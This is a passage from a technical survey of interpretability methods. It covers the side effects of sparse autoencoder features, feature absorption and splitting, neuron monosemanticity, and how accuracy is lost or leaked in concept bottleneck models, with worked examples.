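The selectivity scores look worse than they are because each denominator sums the changes in many unrelated values. The four concepts have 11 possible values in total, and seven to nine of these belong to concepts other than the target. At a selectivity of 0.3, steering changes the average unrelated value roughly 40 percent as much as the target. That is still a large side effect for a feature that appears to stand for one concept. More correlation in the training data did not consistently lower selectivity. For TopK SAEs, it fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma.

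When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. Suppose a tense feature raises "past" by 2 and "positive" by 0.5, and a sentiment feature raises "positive" by 1.5. Steering both raises "positive" by 2, which is exactly the sum, but the tense feature still changes sentiment. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that each one controls a single concept.

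The gap may exist because Mueller and colleagues chose features by what the features respond to, and Arad and colleagues had found that features that detect a concept rarely promote its words. The selectivity scores also come from a very strong push and may not hold for weaker ones. The study used only four concepts and artificial sentences, so it shows that high disentanglement scores can coexist with large side effects, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

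### The same feature in different contexts

If effects always added up, a user could measure each feature's side effects once and cancel them by adjusting other features. This would work only if a feature had the same effect in every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this in one layer of Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the changes in the logits. One of its measures is the average similarity between these changes:

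consistency = average over pairs of contexts of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b)

Here Δₐ is the list of logit changes in context a. The cosine similarity keeps its sign, so opposite changes give −1.

The study compares "value-like" features, which carry stored facts such as which country a city is in, with "pointer-like" features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. One would expect a pointer-like feature's effect to vary more than that of a feature for France, since copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits.

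Very few value-like or pointer-like features had a stable effect. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 value-like features had measurable effects in at least eight contexts, but only 25 of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Depending on the type of SAE, another 14 to 36 percent had effects that varied in a structured way, usually within a few directions. Of 239 pointer-like features, three had effects in one consistent direction, and another three had effects that stayed within a few directions.

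Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activation, so the variation must arise in the later layers. For example, removing a France feature might raise "Japan" after one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish words after another. Many features fitted none of the patterns the study looked for, but the criteria for a consistent direction are strict, so the effects of these features may still have a pattern. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust any single number for a feature's effect on the output. The name "France" may correctly describe when the feature fires, but a reader may not be able to predict from it what removing the feature would do.

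### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has several narrow features for something that one feature could represent. For example, Braun and colleagues found separate features in GPT-2 Small for "by" in "led by" and "by" in "stop by". Each feature can be clear, but an explanation that lists only the strongest few may understate the concept's contribution to the prediction. If ten features contribute equally to a prediction of past tense, any three of them account for only 30 percent of the concept's contribution.

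Feature absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes it using features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S but did not fire on "short". A more specific feature for "short" fired instead and also supplied the first-letter information.

Training favors this because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. The word "short" then gives the activation s + t. An SAE can rebuild it with two features of strength 1, at an L1 penalty of 2, or with one feature that points along s + t, at a penalty of about 1.41. Every "short" starts with S, so the combined feature never adds s by mistake. The SAE still needs the general feature for all the other words with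 S, so that feature ends up meaning "starts with S, except for short". Its best examples would all fit the simpler name "starts with S", so a reader couldn't find the exception from them.

A larger dictionary tends to split concepts further, so it is unclear whether any size gives the right units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) looked for units that are complete and can't be broken down further. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others could only replace features that the smaller SAE already had.

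Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An explanation could therefore name either Einstein or the three more general concepts, and neither is uniquely correct. They recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task, or using a different method to look for basic units.

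The number of active features matters too. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, features that fired on at least half of all activations were very stable under paraphrase. Rare features, which fired on 0.5 to 5 percent, were much less stable, and their stability fell as the SAEs grew.

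Larger SAEs usually have both a bigger dictionary and a higher k, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the dictionary had almost no effect (0.575 against 0.570). In the largest dictionary, the same increase in k reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Raising k therefore shrinks the remainder that the features leave unexplained, but makes the rare features less reliable.

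Features become less stable when more of them can be active, because the cutoff then falls between scores that are closer together. Suppose the highest feature scores on a text are 5, 4, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. With k = 2, the cutoff falls between 4 and 1.02, so small changes in wording won't affect which features are active. With k = 4, it falls between 1.01 and 1.00, so a tiny change can make one feature replace another. Active features closest to the cutoff were inactive in the paraphrase 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it.

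Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above the features closest to displacing them when the wording changes. The term raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. A feature for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase drops that word, so perfect sensitivity isn't always the goal. But low sensitivity is a serious problem for features that are supposed to represent meaning, because two sentences that say the same thing would get different explanations.

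### Concepts that occupy several directions

A concept spread over many features could still lie within one small region of the activation space. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, therefore study subspaces, which are sets of directions taken together. They train probes on the part of the activation inside a concept's subspace and on the part outside it, which gives four measures:

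- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside its subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of predicting it from outside. (Research on bottleneck models uses this word for something else.)
- Purity is the error rate when predicting a different concept from inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate when predicting that other concept from outside.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Ideally, it contains all the information about gender and none about profession, and removing it leaves the information about profession intact.

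Naowarat and colleagues tested this on short biographies labeled with two genders and 28 professions, using BERT, an older language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They found one gender subspace from the directions of an ordinary linear classifier and another with LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it. A linear classifier could read as much about gender from either subspace as from the full representation. But removing the LEACE subspace left almost no readable information about gender, while removing the classifier's subspace left a lot.

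BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and a method can find a subspace that predicts gender very well without capturing all the gender information. So if someone ablates the classifier's gender directions and the predicted profession doesn't change, the model may still be using gender information from elsewhere.

The outcome also depends on the concept. In the speech model HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues could confine information about speech sounds to a subspace separate from speaker information. Speaker information was also separate from the sounds, but they couldn't confine it to a compact subspace that worked for new speakers. LEACE's guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only the data used to fit the method, and on new data some information remained outside the subspace.

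### Correlated concepts in image models

Concept labels help prevent features from mixing concepts, but less so when the concepts usually appear together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) point out in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that labels typically show whether a concept is in the image but not where. A model can therefore predict a concept correctly from some other part of the image.

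Suppose cubes and spheres are either both present or both absent in 95 percent of the training images. A model that reports a cube exactly when it detects a sphere is right about cubes 95 percent of the time. Only the remaining 5 percent of images train it to recognize cubes themselves. If it doesn't learn to do so, it will list a cube in its explanation of a picture that contains only a sphere.

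Heidemann and colleagues tested this with computer-generated images that each contained two to four of six possible shapes, treating each shape as a concept. As the correlation between concepts increased, so did the risk that the model could not tell them apart. Their initial results suggest that giving some errors more weight in the training loss could help.

Correlation also makes mixing harder to measure. When the true concept labels are correlated, as with Do and Tran's beards and short hair, even perfect features carry some information about each other. The labels in a widely used collection of bird photographs, for example, are highly correlated. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* that disentanglement scores usually treat any relation between features as a flaw. A feature should instead count as mixed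 only if it carries more information about other concepts than its true label does.

Their oracle impurity score makes this comparison. They train a network to predict every concept from each learned concept, and record how well it does as an AUC, the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. They then do the same starting from the true labels. If A is the table of AUCs for the learned concepts, B the table for the true labels and k the number of concepts, then

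impurity = (2/k) · √( Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)² )

Suppose the true labels for "bed" and "pillow" each predict the other with an AUC of 0.80. If the learned features predict their own concepts perfectly and each other's with an AUC of 0.95, the impurity is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21. If they predicted each other's concepts with an AUC of only 0.80, the impurity would be zero, even though the concepts are correlated.

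Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also showed how well a feature can hide information about other concepts. They created artificial data with five concepts, where a value between 0.95 and 1 meant that a concept was present and a value between 0 and 0.05 meant that it was absent. They divided each range into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts. Someone who reads 0.97 as "present" sees a clean feature, but the exact number also encodes the other four concepts. The impurity scores detected this, but the standard disentanglement measures did not reliably detect it. The head of a bottleneck model receives the exact numbers, so it can use information that a reader would not expect from the concept's name.

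*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) presents a method for separating concepts in a classifier that is already trained. The method starts with a direction for each concept in the classifier's activations. Correlated concepts tend to have overlapping directions, so the method adjusts them with a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular. On celebrity photographs and artificial images of birds, the adjusted directions could suppress a shortcut that the classifier relied on while affecting correlated concepts less than the original directions did. These results are better evidence of separation than the perpendicular directions themselves, since Mueller and colleagues warn that methods that optimize for perpendicular features may not find independent mechanisms.

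### Are neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from the belief that individual neurons mix concepts too much to explain a model. Several papers from late 2026 challenge this belief, using "neuron" to mean a hidden unit inside an MLP sublayer. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, raw activations scored worse on disentanglement than SAEs, but those activations were entries in a layer's output, not MLP hidden units, so the results don't conflict.

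Cammarata reinterprets the best-known evidence for mixing, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after Cammarata retrained a version of the same size on the same data, with modern architectural improvements. This suggests that the original mixing was partly a training problem, not something networks must do when they run out of space. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars may not have been mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

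Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures seem to develop when a neuron extends from one concept to a related one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Whether this counts as one concept is a matter of judgment, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on that judgment and on how many weak activations one includes.

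Tigges and colleagues tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of the neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all their influence. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do mix concepts.

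*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

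The evidence against mixing is fairly strong, but these papers give less reason to doubt that concepts are spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest because it has so many more in total.

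If the neuron results hold up, explanations could avoid several problems with SAEs. Neurons are part of the model, so together they reproduce the sublayer's output exactly. They also don't change when someone trains a new dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A complete explanation of one prediction would still need a very long list of neurons, and any short list would leave something out.

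Some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Even if Hilton is right, most neurons could still have one main job, because researchers can know what each part does without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

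## The accuracy cost of predicting from concepts alone

The predicted concepts fully determine a concept bottleneck model's prediction, because its head receives nothing else. But the head can't use anything the concepts leave out, so these models often classify fewer images correctly than unrestricted networks. Several designs recover most of the lost accuracy, in some cases by using information that the concept names don't describe.

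### Why a bottleneck loses accuracy

The list of concepts may not distinguish all the classes. When several classes share a combination of concepts, the head can do no better than pick the most common one. The highest accuracy any head can reach is therefore

best accuracy = Σ P(c) · max over y of P(y | c)

where the sum runs over the combinations of concepts c, and y stands for a class. Suppose 70 percent of bird photographs show a combination found in only one species, and the other 30 percent show combinations that two species share equally. No head can then exceed 0.7 + 0.3 · ½, or 85 percent. An unrestricted network could do better by using, say, the shape of the tail, if the list doesn't include it.

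A model can also lose accuracy when its concepts are sufficient, if the rule that combines them is too simple. Designers often choose a linear head because a person can read its weights. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show the problem with exclusive-or, a task whose answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear rule answers yes when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive, where each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. To be right in all four cases, it would have to satisfy

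- neither concept present: b < 0
- only the first present: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second present: w₂ + b > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. If the four cases are equally common, a linear rule can't get more than 75 percent right, even though the concepts determine the answer completely.

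The same thing happens in MNIST-Addition, where a model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digit in each image. Debot and Marra's models have a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. For the sum 7, a linear rule would have to accept 0 + 7 and 1 + 6 but reject 0 + 6 and 1 + 7. No linear rule can do this, because the two accepted pairs contain the same digits in the same positions as the two rejected pairs, so the accepted pairs' scores add up to the same total as the rejected pairs' scores.

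A neural network can serve as the head and learn such rules, but its weights are much harder to read. Logical rules are a compromise. Debot and Marra added rules from a decision tree to a model that predicts with learned logic rules, and the model then predicted the sums from the digits alone with near-perfect accuracy.

### How much accuracy recent designs give up

Three papers report little or no loss of accuracy, though they measure the loss against different models. *CoLiDR* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) builds concepts from the factors that a VAE has learned. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from QPM, an existing classifier that uses at most five features per class, and splits its mixed features into concepts.

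| Method | Data | Concepts | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLiDR | dSprites (simple shapes) | 6 | Ordinary bottleneck model | 92.9% against 92.4% |
| CoLiDR | Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 6 | Ordinary bottleneck model | 91.6% against 91.3% |
| CoLiDR | CelebA (celebrity faces) | 20 | Ordinary bottleneck model | 82.8% for both |
| CoLiDR | AWA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 30 | Ordinary bottleneck model | 52.1% against 53.1% |
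| FaCT | ImageNet | 8,192 or 16,384 | Same network without the SAE | Less than 3% lower |
| FaCT | CUB (200 bird species) | 1,024 or 2,048 | Same network without the SAE | Less than 1% lower in later layers |
| MonoQPM | CUB | 2.6 per QPM feature | QPM before splitting | Identical |
| MonoQPM | ImageNet | 4.9 per QPM feature | QPM before splitting | Identical |

Only the FaCT rows compare a concept model with one that isn't restricted to concepts. Sinha and colleagues show that building concepts from disentangled factors loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck. But they report no accuracy for an unrestricted network, so we can't tell how much accuracy the bottleneck itself loses.

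CoLiDR passes each VAE factor through its own small network and defines each concept as a weighted sum of the results. For example, "black hair" can combine a factor for darkness with several factors for hair, and the factor for darkness can also contribute to "beard". GlanceNets, an earlier design, tie each concept to a single factor. Another part of CoLiDR turns the concepts back into factors, and training penalizes any mismatch with the original factors. A linear head then predicts from the labeled concepts.

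In dSprites, all six factors that generated the image are concepts, and the answer depends on two of them. The concepts therefore contain enough information to determine the answer, so the 7 percent of wrong answers must come from errors in predicting the concepts or from the linear rule. On AWA2, CoLiDR predicted 36 percent of the concepts incorrectly but classified the animal correctly 52 percent of the time. This could mean that the concept scores contain information about the animal beyond the concepts, but Sinha and colleagues did not measure this leakage.

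CoLiDR's concepts seemed to depend on more appropriate parts of the image. On CelebA, heatmaps of a concept's two most important factors had an average overlap of 0.63 with the correct region, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary bottleneck model. The two models were equally accurate on this data set, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

### An exact sum of concepts

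FaCT makes splicing a permanent part of the model. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so the remainder never reaches the output. Some accuracy is lost as a result, but every logit then comes from the concepts. To divide the logit among them, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a network made of B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer computes

output = (w·x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

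where x is the input, w is a list of weights with length 1, and B is a fixed number. The cosine factor reduces the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For any one image, the factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A stack of these layers does the same. Since neither the layers nor the SAE add constants, the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the logit. In one example, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3 percent of the logit for "school bus".

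The classes share concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When the model labeled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts such as "ball" and "jersey" contributed to both classes' logits. Methods such as CRAFT, which find separate concepts for each class, can list similar concepts twice without showing that they are the same.

An exact sum still doesn't show how the output would change if a concept were removed, because the weights change with the input. With B = 2, weights of (1, 0) and two concepts with strengths of 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all credited to the first concept. Removing the second concept, whose contribution was zero, raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, an increase of two thirds.

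The contributions identify important concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. At earlier layers, however, much of the fall came from a few concepts that were active on every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. If so, an early-layer explanation can attribute part of a logit to something that isn't a concept in the ordinary sense.

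FaCT's explanations can also be long. Its SAEs keep between 16 and 64 concepts at each location in an image, depending on the layer, and the whole image can activate many more. Far fewer concepts cover 80 percent of the positive contributions to a single logit, but this shorter list no longer gives the exact sum. The sum describes FaCT's own prediction, which can differ from the prediction of the network it came from.

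Language model researchers train probes on SAE features more often than they make the whole model predict from those features. Mueller and colleagues' probes needed about ten features per concept, so using only one feature per concept to explain a prediction would usually reduce accuracy, even if the SAE contained all the relevant information.

### When the winning class hides the cost

In QPM, the score of a class is the plain sum of the few features assigned to it. Each feature serves many classes, so it often detects several things. One feature, for example, responded to both gulls and sparrows. MonoQPM separates these by grouping the cases where a feature fires according to which neurons in earlier layers were active. To test this, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPM on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Many features responded to both birds and cars, and MonoQPM separated the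 two perfectly without any labels marking which was which.

MonoQPM has the same accuracy as QPM by design. When a feature fires, MonoQPM finds the highest-scoring class that uses it and keeps only the concepts assigned to that class. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the explanation partly circular. If QPM already scores gull above sparrow, MonoQPM keeps the gull concept, so that concept isn't independent evidence for the gull.

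Limiting the network to a few features per class worsens its full prediction more than its accuracy. On ImageNet, the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, was 0.96 for the unrestricted network, 1.35 for QPM and 1.36 for MonoQPM. The typical probability of the correct class therefore fell from about 38 percent to 26 percent under this limit. Splitting the features into concepts made almost no further difference.

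Splitting did improve the ranking of the other classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. With an 88 percent guarantee on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66 percent as large as QPM's. On a related measure, which is lower when fewer wrong classes look plausible, the unrestricted network scored 5.49, QPM 20.46 and MonoQPM 16.45, so MonoQPM closed about a quarter of the gap between QPM and the unrestricted network. On CUB, MonoQPM did slightly better than the unrestricted network by this measure (1.97 against 2.05), but worse by another that is less sensitive to unlikely classes (1.03 against 0.65).

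### Winning accuracy back with a side channel

The usual way to recover accuracy is to add a side channel, which passes information from the image to the head alongside the concepts. In a concept residual model, for example, the side channel is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, while the Concept Memory Reasoner uses it to select which of several learned logic rules to apply.

Concept embedding models have a less obvious side channel. For each concept, the model computes two lists of numbers from the image, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent", and gives the head the mixture

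c · z⁺ + (1 − c) · z⁻

where c is the predicted score of the concept. If two birds both have a score of 1 for "curved beak", the head receives each bird's own z⁺, which may differ in ways that reveal the species. The explanation lists the same concept for both birds, although the head received different information.

A side channel can also compensate for a head that is too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. For example, a linear head can't compute exclusive-or from two concepts, but the side channel could supply two extra numbers, "first concept only" and "second concept only", for the head to add. The side channel then adds no information beyond the concepts, but a person reading the weights would see the answer coming from two unnamed numbers.

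To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra switch it off by replacing its output with a value that is the same for every image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same:

SIS = P( prediction with the side channel = prediction without it )

A score of 100 percent means that the side channel never changes the model's answer. In practice, researchers estimate the score on n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

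P( |estimate − true score| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 test cases, ε is about 0.043, so a measured score of 60 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 55.7 to 64.3 percent. Debot and Marra give an interval of 58 to 62 percent for this case, but an interval that narrow would require about 4,600 test cases.

Five kinds of side-channel model had low scores on CelebA and MNIST-Addition when trained only for accuracy. Even the models with flexible heads had low scores on MNIST-Addition, though they could have solved the task from the concepts alone. A model may therefore use its side channel just because it is available.

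Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the outputs with and without the side channel. The scores rose substantially, and a stronger penalty generally meant more independence but lower accuracy. The drop could be very small. For a model with a linear head on CelebA, the most accurate version reached 84.94 percent without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed numbers from the side channel, whereas with it the largest weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair.

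On MNIST-Addition, models with flexible heads could stay accurate without relying on the side channel. Models with linear heads were accurate only when they depended on it completely, and those that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate. A low SIS therefore doesn't always mean that concepts are missing, because the head may be too simple to predict accurately from the concepts it has.

Disentangling the side channel from the concepts would not solve the problem because, as Debot and Marra point out, the channel can still carry other information about the answer that the head relies on. Concept information in the channel also does no harm if the head doesn't use the channel.

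The SIS counts only changes in the answer, so it misses a side channel that raises the probability of "young" from 55 to 95 percent. Unrelated predictions can also agree by chance. Two predictors that each answer yes to a random 80 percent of images agree on 68 percent of them. The comparison before and after the penalty is also slightly uneven. Models trained with the penalty learn what to put in place of the side channel, while most of the others receive an average value that may never have appeared in training, so some of their low scores could come from the unfamiliar input.

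### Leakage through the concept scores

Even without a side channel, the exact value of a concept score can tell the head more than the concept's name does. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure this concept-to-label leakage for each concept i as

leakage = max( 0, I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ*; y)/H(y) )

where cᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ* the true label and y the class. The first fraction is the share of the uncertainty about the class that the score removes, and the second is the share that the true label would remove.

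Suppose there are four equally common species, and two of them have curved beaks. Knowing whether a bird's beak is curved removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about its species, or half. If the model gives the four species curved-beak scores of 0.03, 0.09, 0.91 and 0.97, the score identifies the species and removes all the uncertainty. The leakage is the difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Rounding the scores to yes or no would reduce it to zero.

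The same comparison can detect leakage between concepts if one replaces the class with the true label of another concept j:

I(cᵢ; cⱼ*)/H(cⱼ*) − I(cᵢ*; cⱼ*)/H(cⱼ*)

The second fraction allows for real correlations between concepts, much as the oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues does with AUCs.

A concept score can contain leaked information even when the measured excess is zero. If the model often makes mistakes about curved beaks, its score for that concept loses some legitimate information about the species, and leaked information can offset the loss. Measuring one concept at a time can also miss information that appears only when the head combines several scores.

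Alshami and colleagues applied the leakage score and four other tests to five bottleneck designs, using CUB and two collections of photographs with labeled object parts. Models that pass exact scores to the head leaked more than models that pass yes-or-no values, but they were often more accurate and easier to train. Part of their accuracy advantage may therefore come from leakage. Models with more accurate concepts leaked less, so designers have at least one way to reduce leakage without restricting the head.

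A model could also predict both concepts and classes accurately while using the image poorly. The benchmark uses a heatmap to measure what share of the evidence for a concept falls inside the region where the concept appears. Results were consistently weak on this measure and on a related test of whether the regions used as evidence for a concept look similar across images. Among models that discover concepts without labels, those based on SAEs found more coherent concepts.

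### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Many comparisons of bottleneck models use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked how much of the accuracy on this data set the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers using only people's labels for 112 concepts in each image, such as a curved beak. The best classifier identified 37.5 percent of the test birds, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is more than 70 percent.

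A model could exceed the 37.5 percent, because only one person labeled each image, so the labels contain mistakes, and because a model may use shades of color that a yes-or-no label doesn't record. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and part of it comes from how researchers prepare the labels. Most use a version in which every image of a species has the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a red wing counts as present even in an image where the bird's body hides it.

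These species-level labels agree with the labels for the individual images in only about 82 percent of cases. A model that predicted exactly the concepts visible in each image would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82 percent, yet published models reach about 95 percent. They can do this by recognizing the species and outputting its typical concepts, in which case the concepts follow from the species prediction rather than explain it.

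Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the models bypass their concepts by training a linear classifier to predict the species from each model's concept scores. They compared the classifier's accuracy with the model's, then repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From exact scores | From yes-or-no values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
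| Ordinary bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With labels for each image, the concept embedding model is about 9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, but its concept scores predict the species less well. A classifier that received the model's internal lists of numbers instead of the scores reached 68.6 percent, so the missing information was in those lists. The ordinary bottleneck passes no such extra information to its classifier. The small gap between its accuracy and that of its scores may just reflect differences in how the two heads learned.

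In the last row, the ordinary bottleneck's yes-or-no values identify 52.1 percent of the birds, while people's labels for the same concepts identify 37.5 percent. This is surprising because the model's values were not better descriptions of the images. Its concept scores had an AUC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A trained model can average out some of the noise in people's labels, but its values probably also contain information about the species that has little to do with the named concepts. This may be another reason true labels explained less than a third of a bird bottleneck model's predictions in ELUDE.

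Rounding makes almost no difference in the rows with species-level labels, because nearly all the information about the species is in the pattern of yes-or-no values, which rounding preserves. The leakage formula would not reveal the problem either. A species-level label depends only on the species, so the true label already carries as much information about the species as a yes-or-no value of the same frequency can.

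Saralajew and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time to see how species information enters the scores. Every model in the table learned from species-level labels. The last column shows how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the exact scores.

| Area each feature can see | Training goal | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
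| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting each feature to a small patch had the largest effect. With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell by 29 points, to near the 37.5 percent achievable from people's labels, while concept accuracy fell by only 5 points. Some of the lost information was probably legitimate, since a small patch can't show a bird's overall shape. Changing the network may also have affected more than its field of view. Training the model to predict species as well raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20, so a designer who looked only at species accuracy would have counted the change as an improvement.

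Even with small patches, concept scores often peaked in the wrong place. Under species-level labels, scores for concepts on the head peaked near the correct spot 80 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for concepts on the body. The model often used the head, which is distinctive in many species, to predict the appearance of the wings and tail. With labels for each image, the figures were 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body. The choice of labels therefore affected what the concepts meant, even when the features and their names stayed the same.

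Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model may need hidden information to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. But that information can mislead someone who uses the concepts to check or correct a prediction. In a final test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, and a person looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

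## Whether faithfulness scores detect unfaithful explanations

A faithfulness score is useful only if unfaithful explanations score badly. Researchers can check this by scoring deliberately spoiled explanations, for example ones whose concepts have been replaced with random directions. Several widely used scores fail this check.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, such as the one used to score FACE and LAD, remove the most important concepts first. The faster the model's accuracy or the logit of the predicted class falls, the better the score. Methods differ in how they delete a concept. ACE, an early method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images, paints the relevant pieces gray. MCD fills them in with plausible content. CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero and rebuilds the activation from the other concepts.

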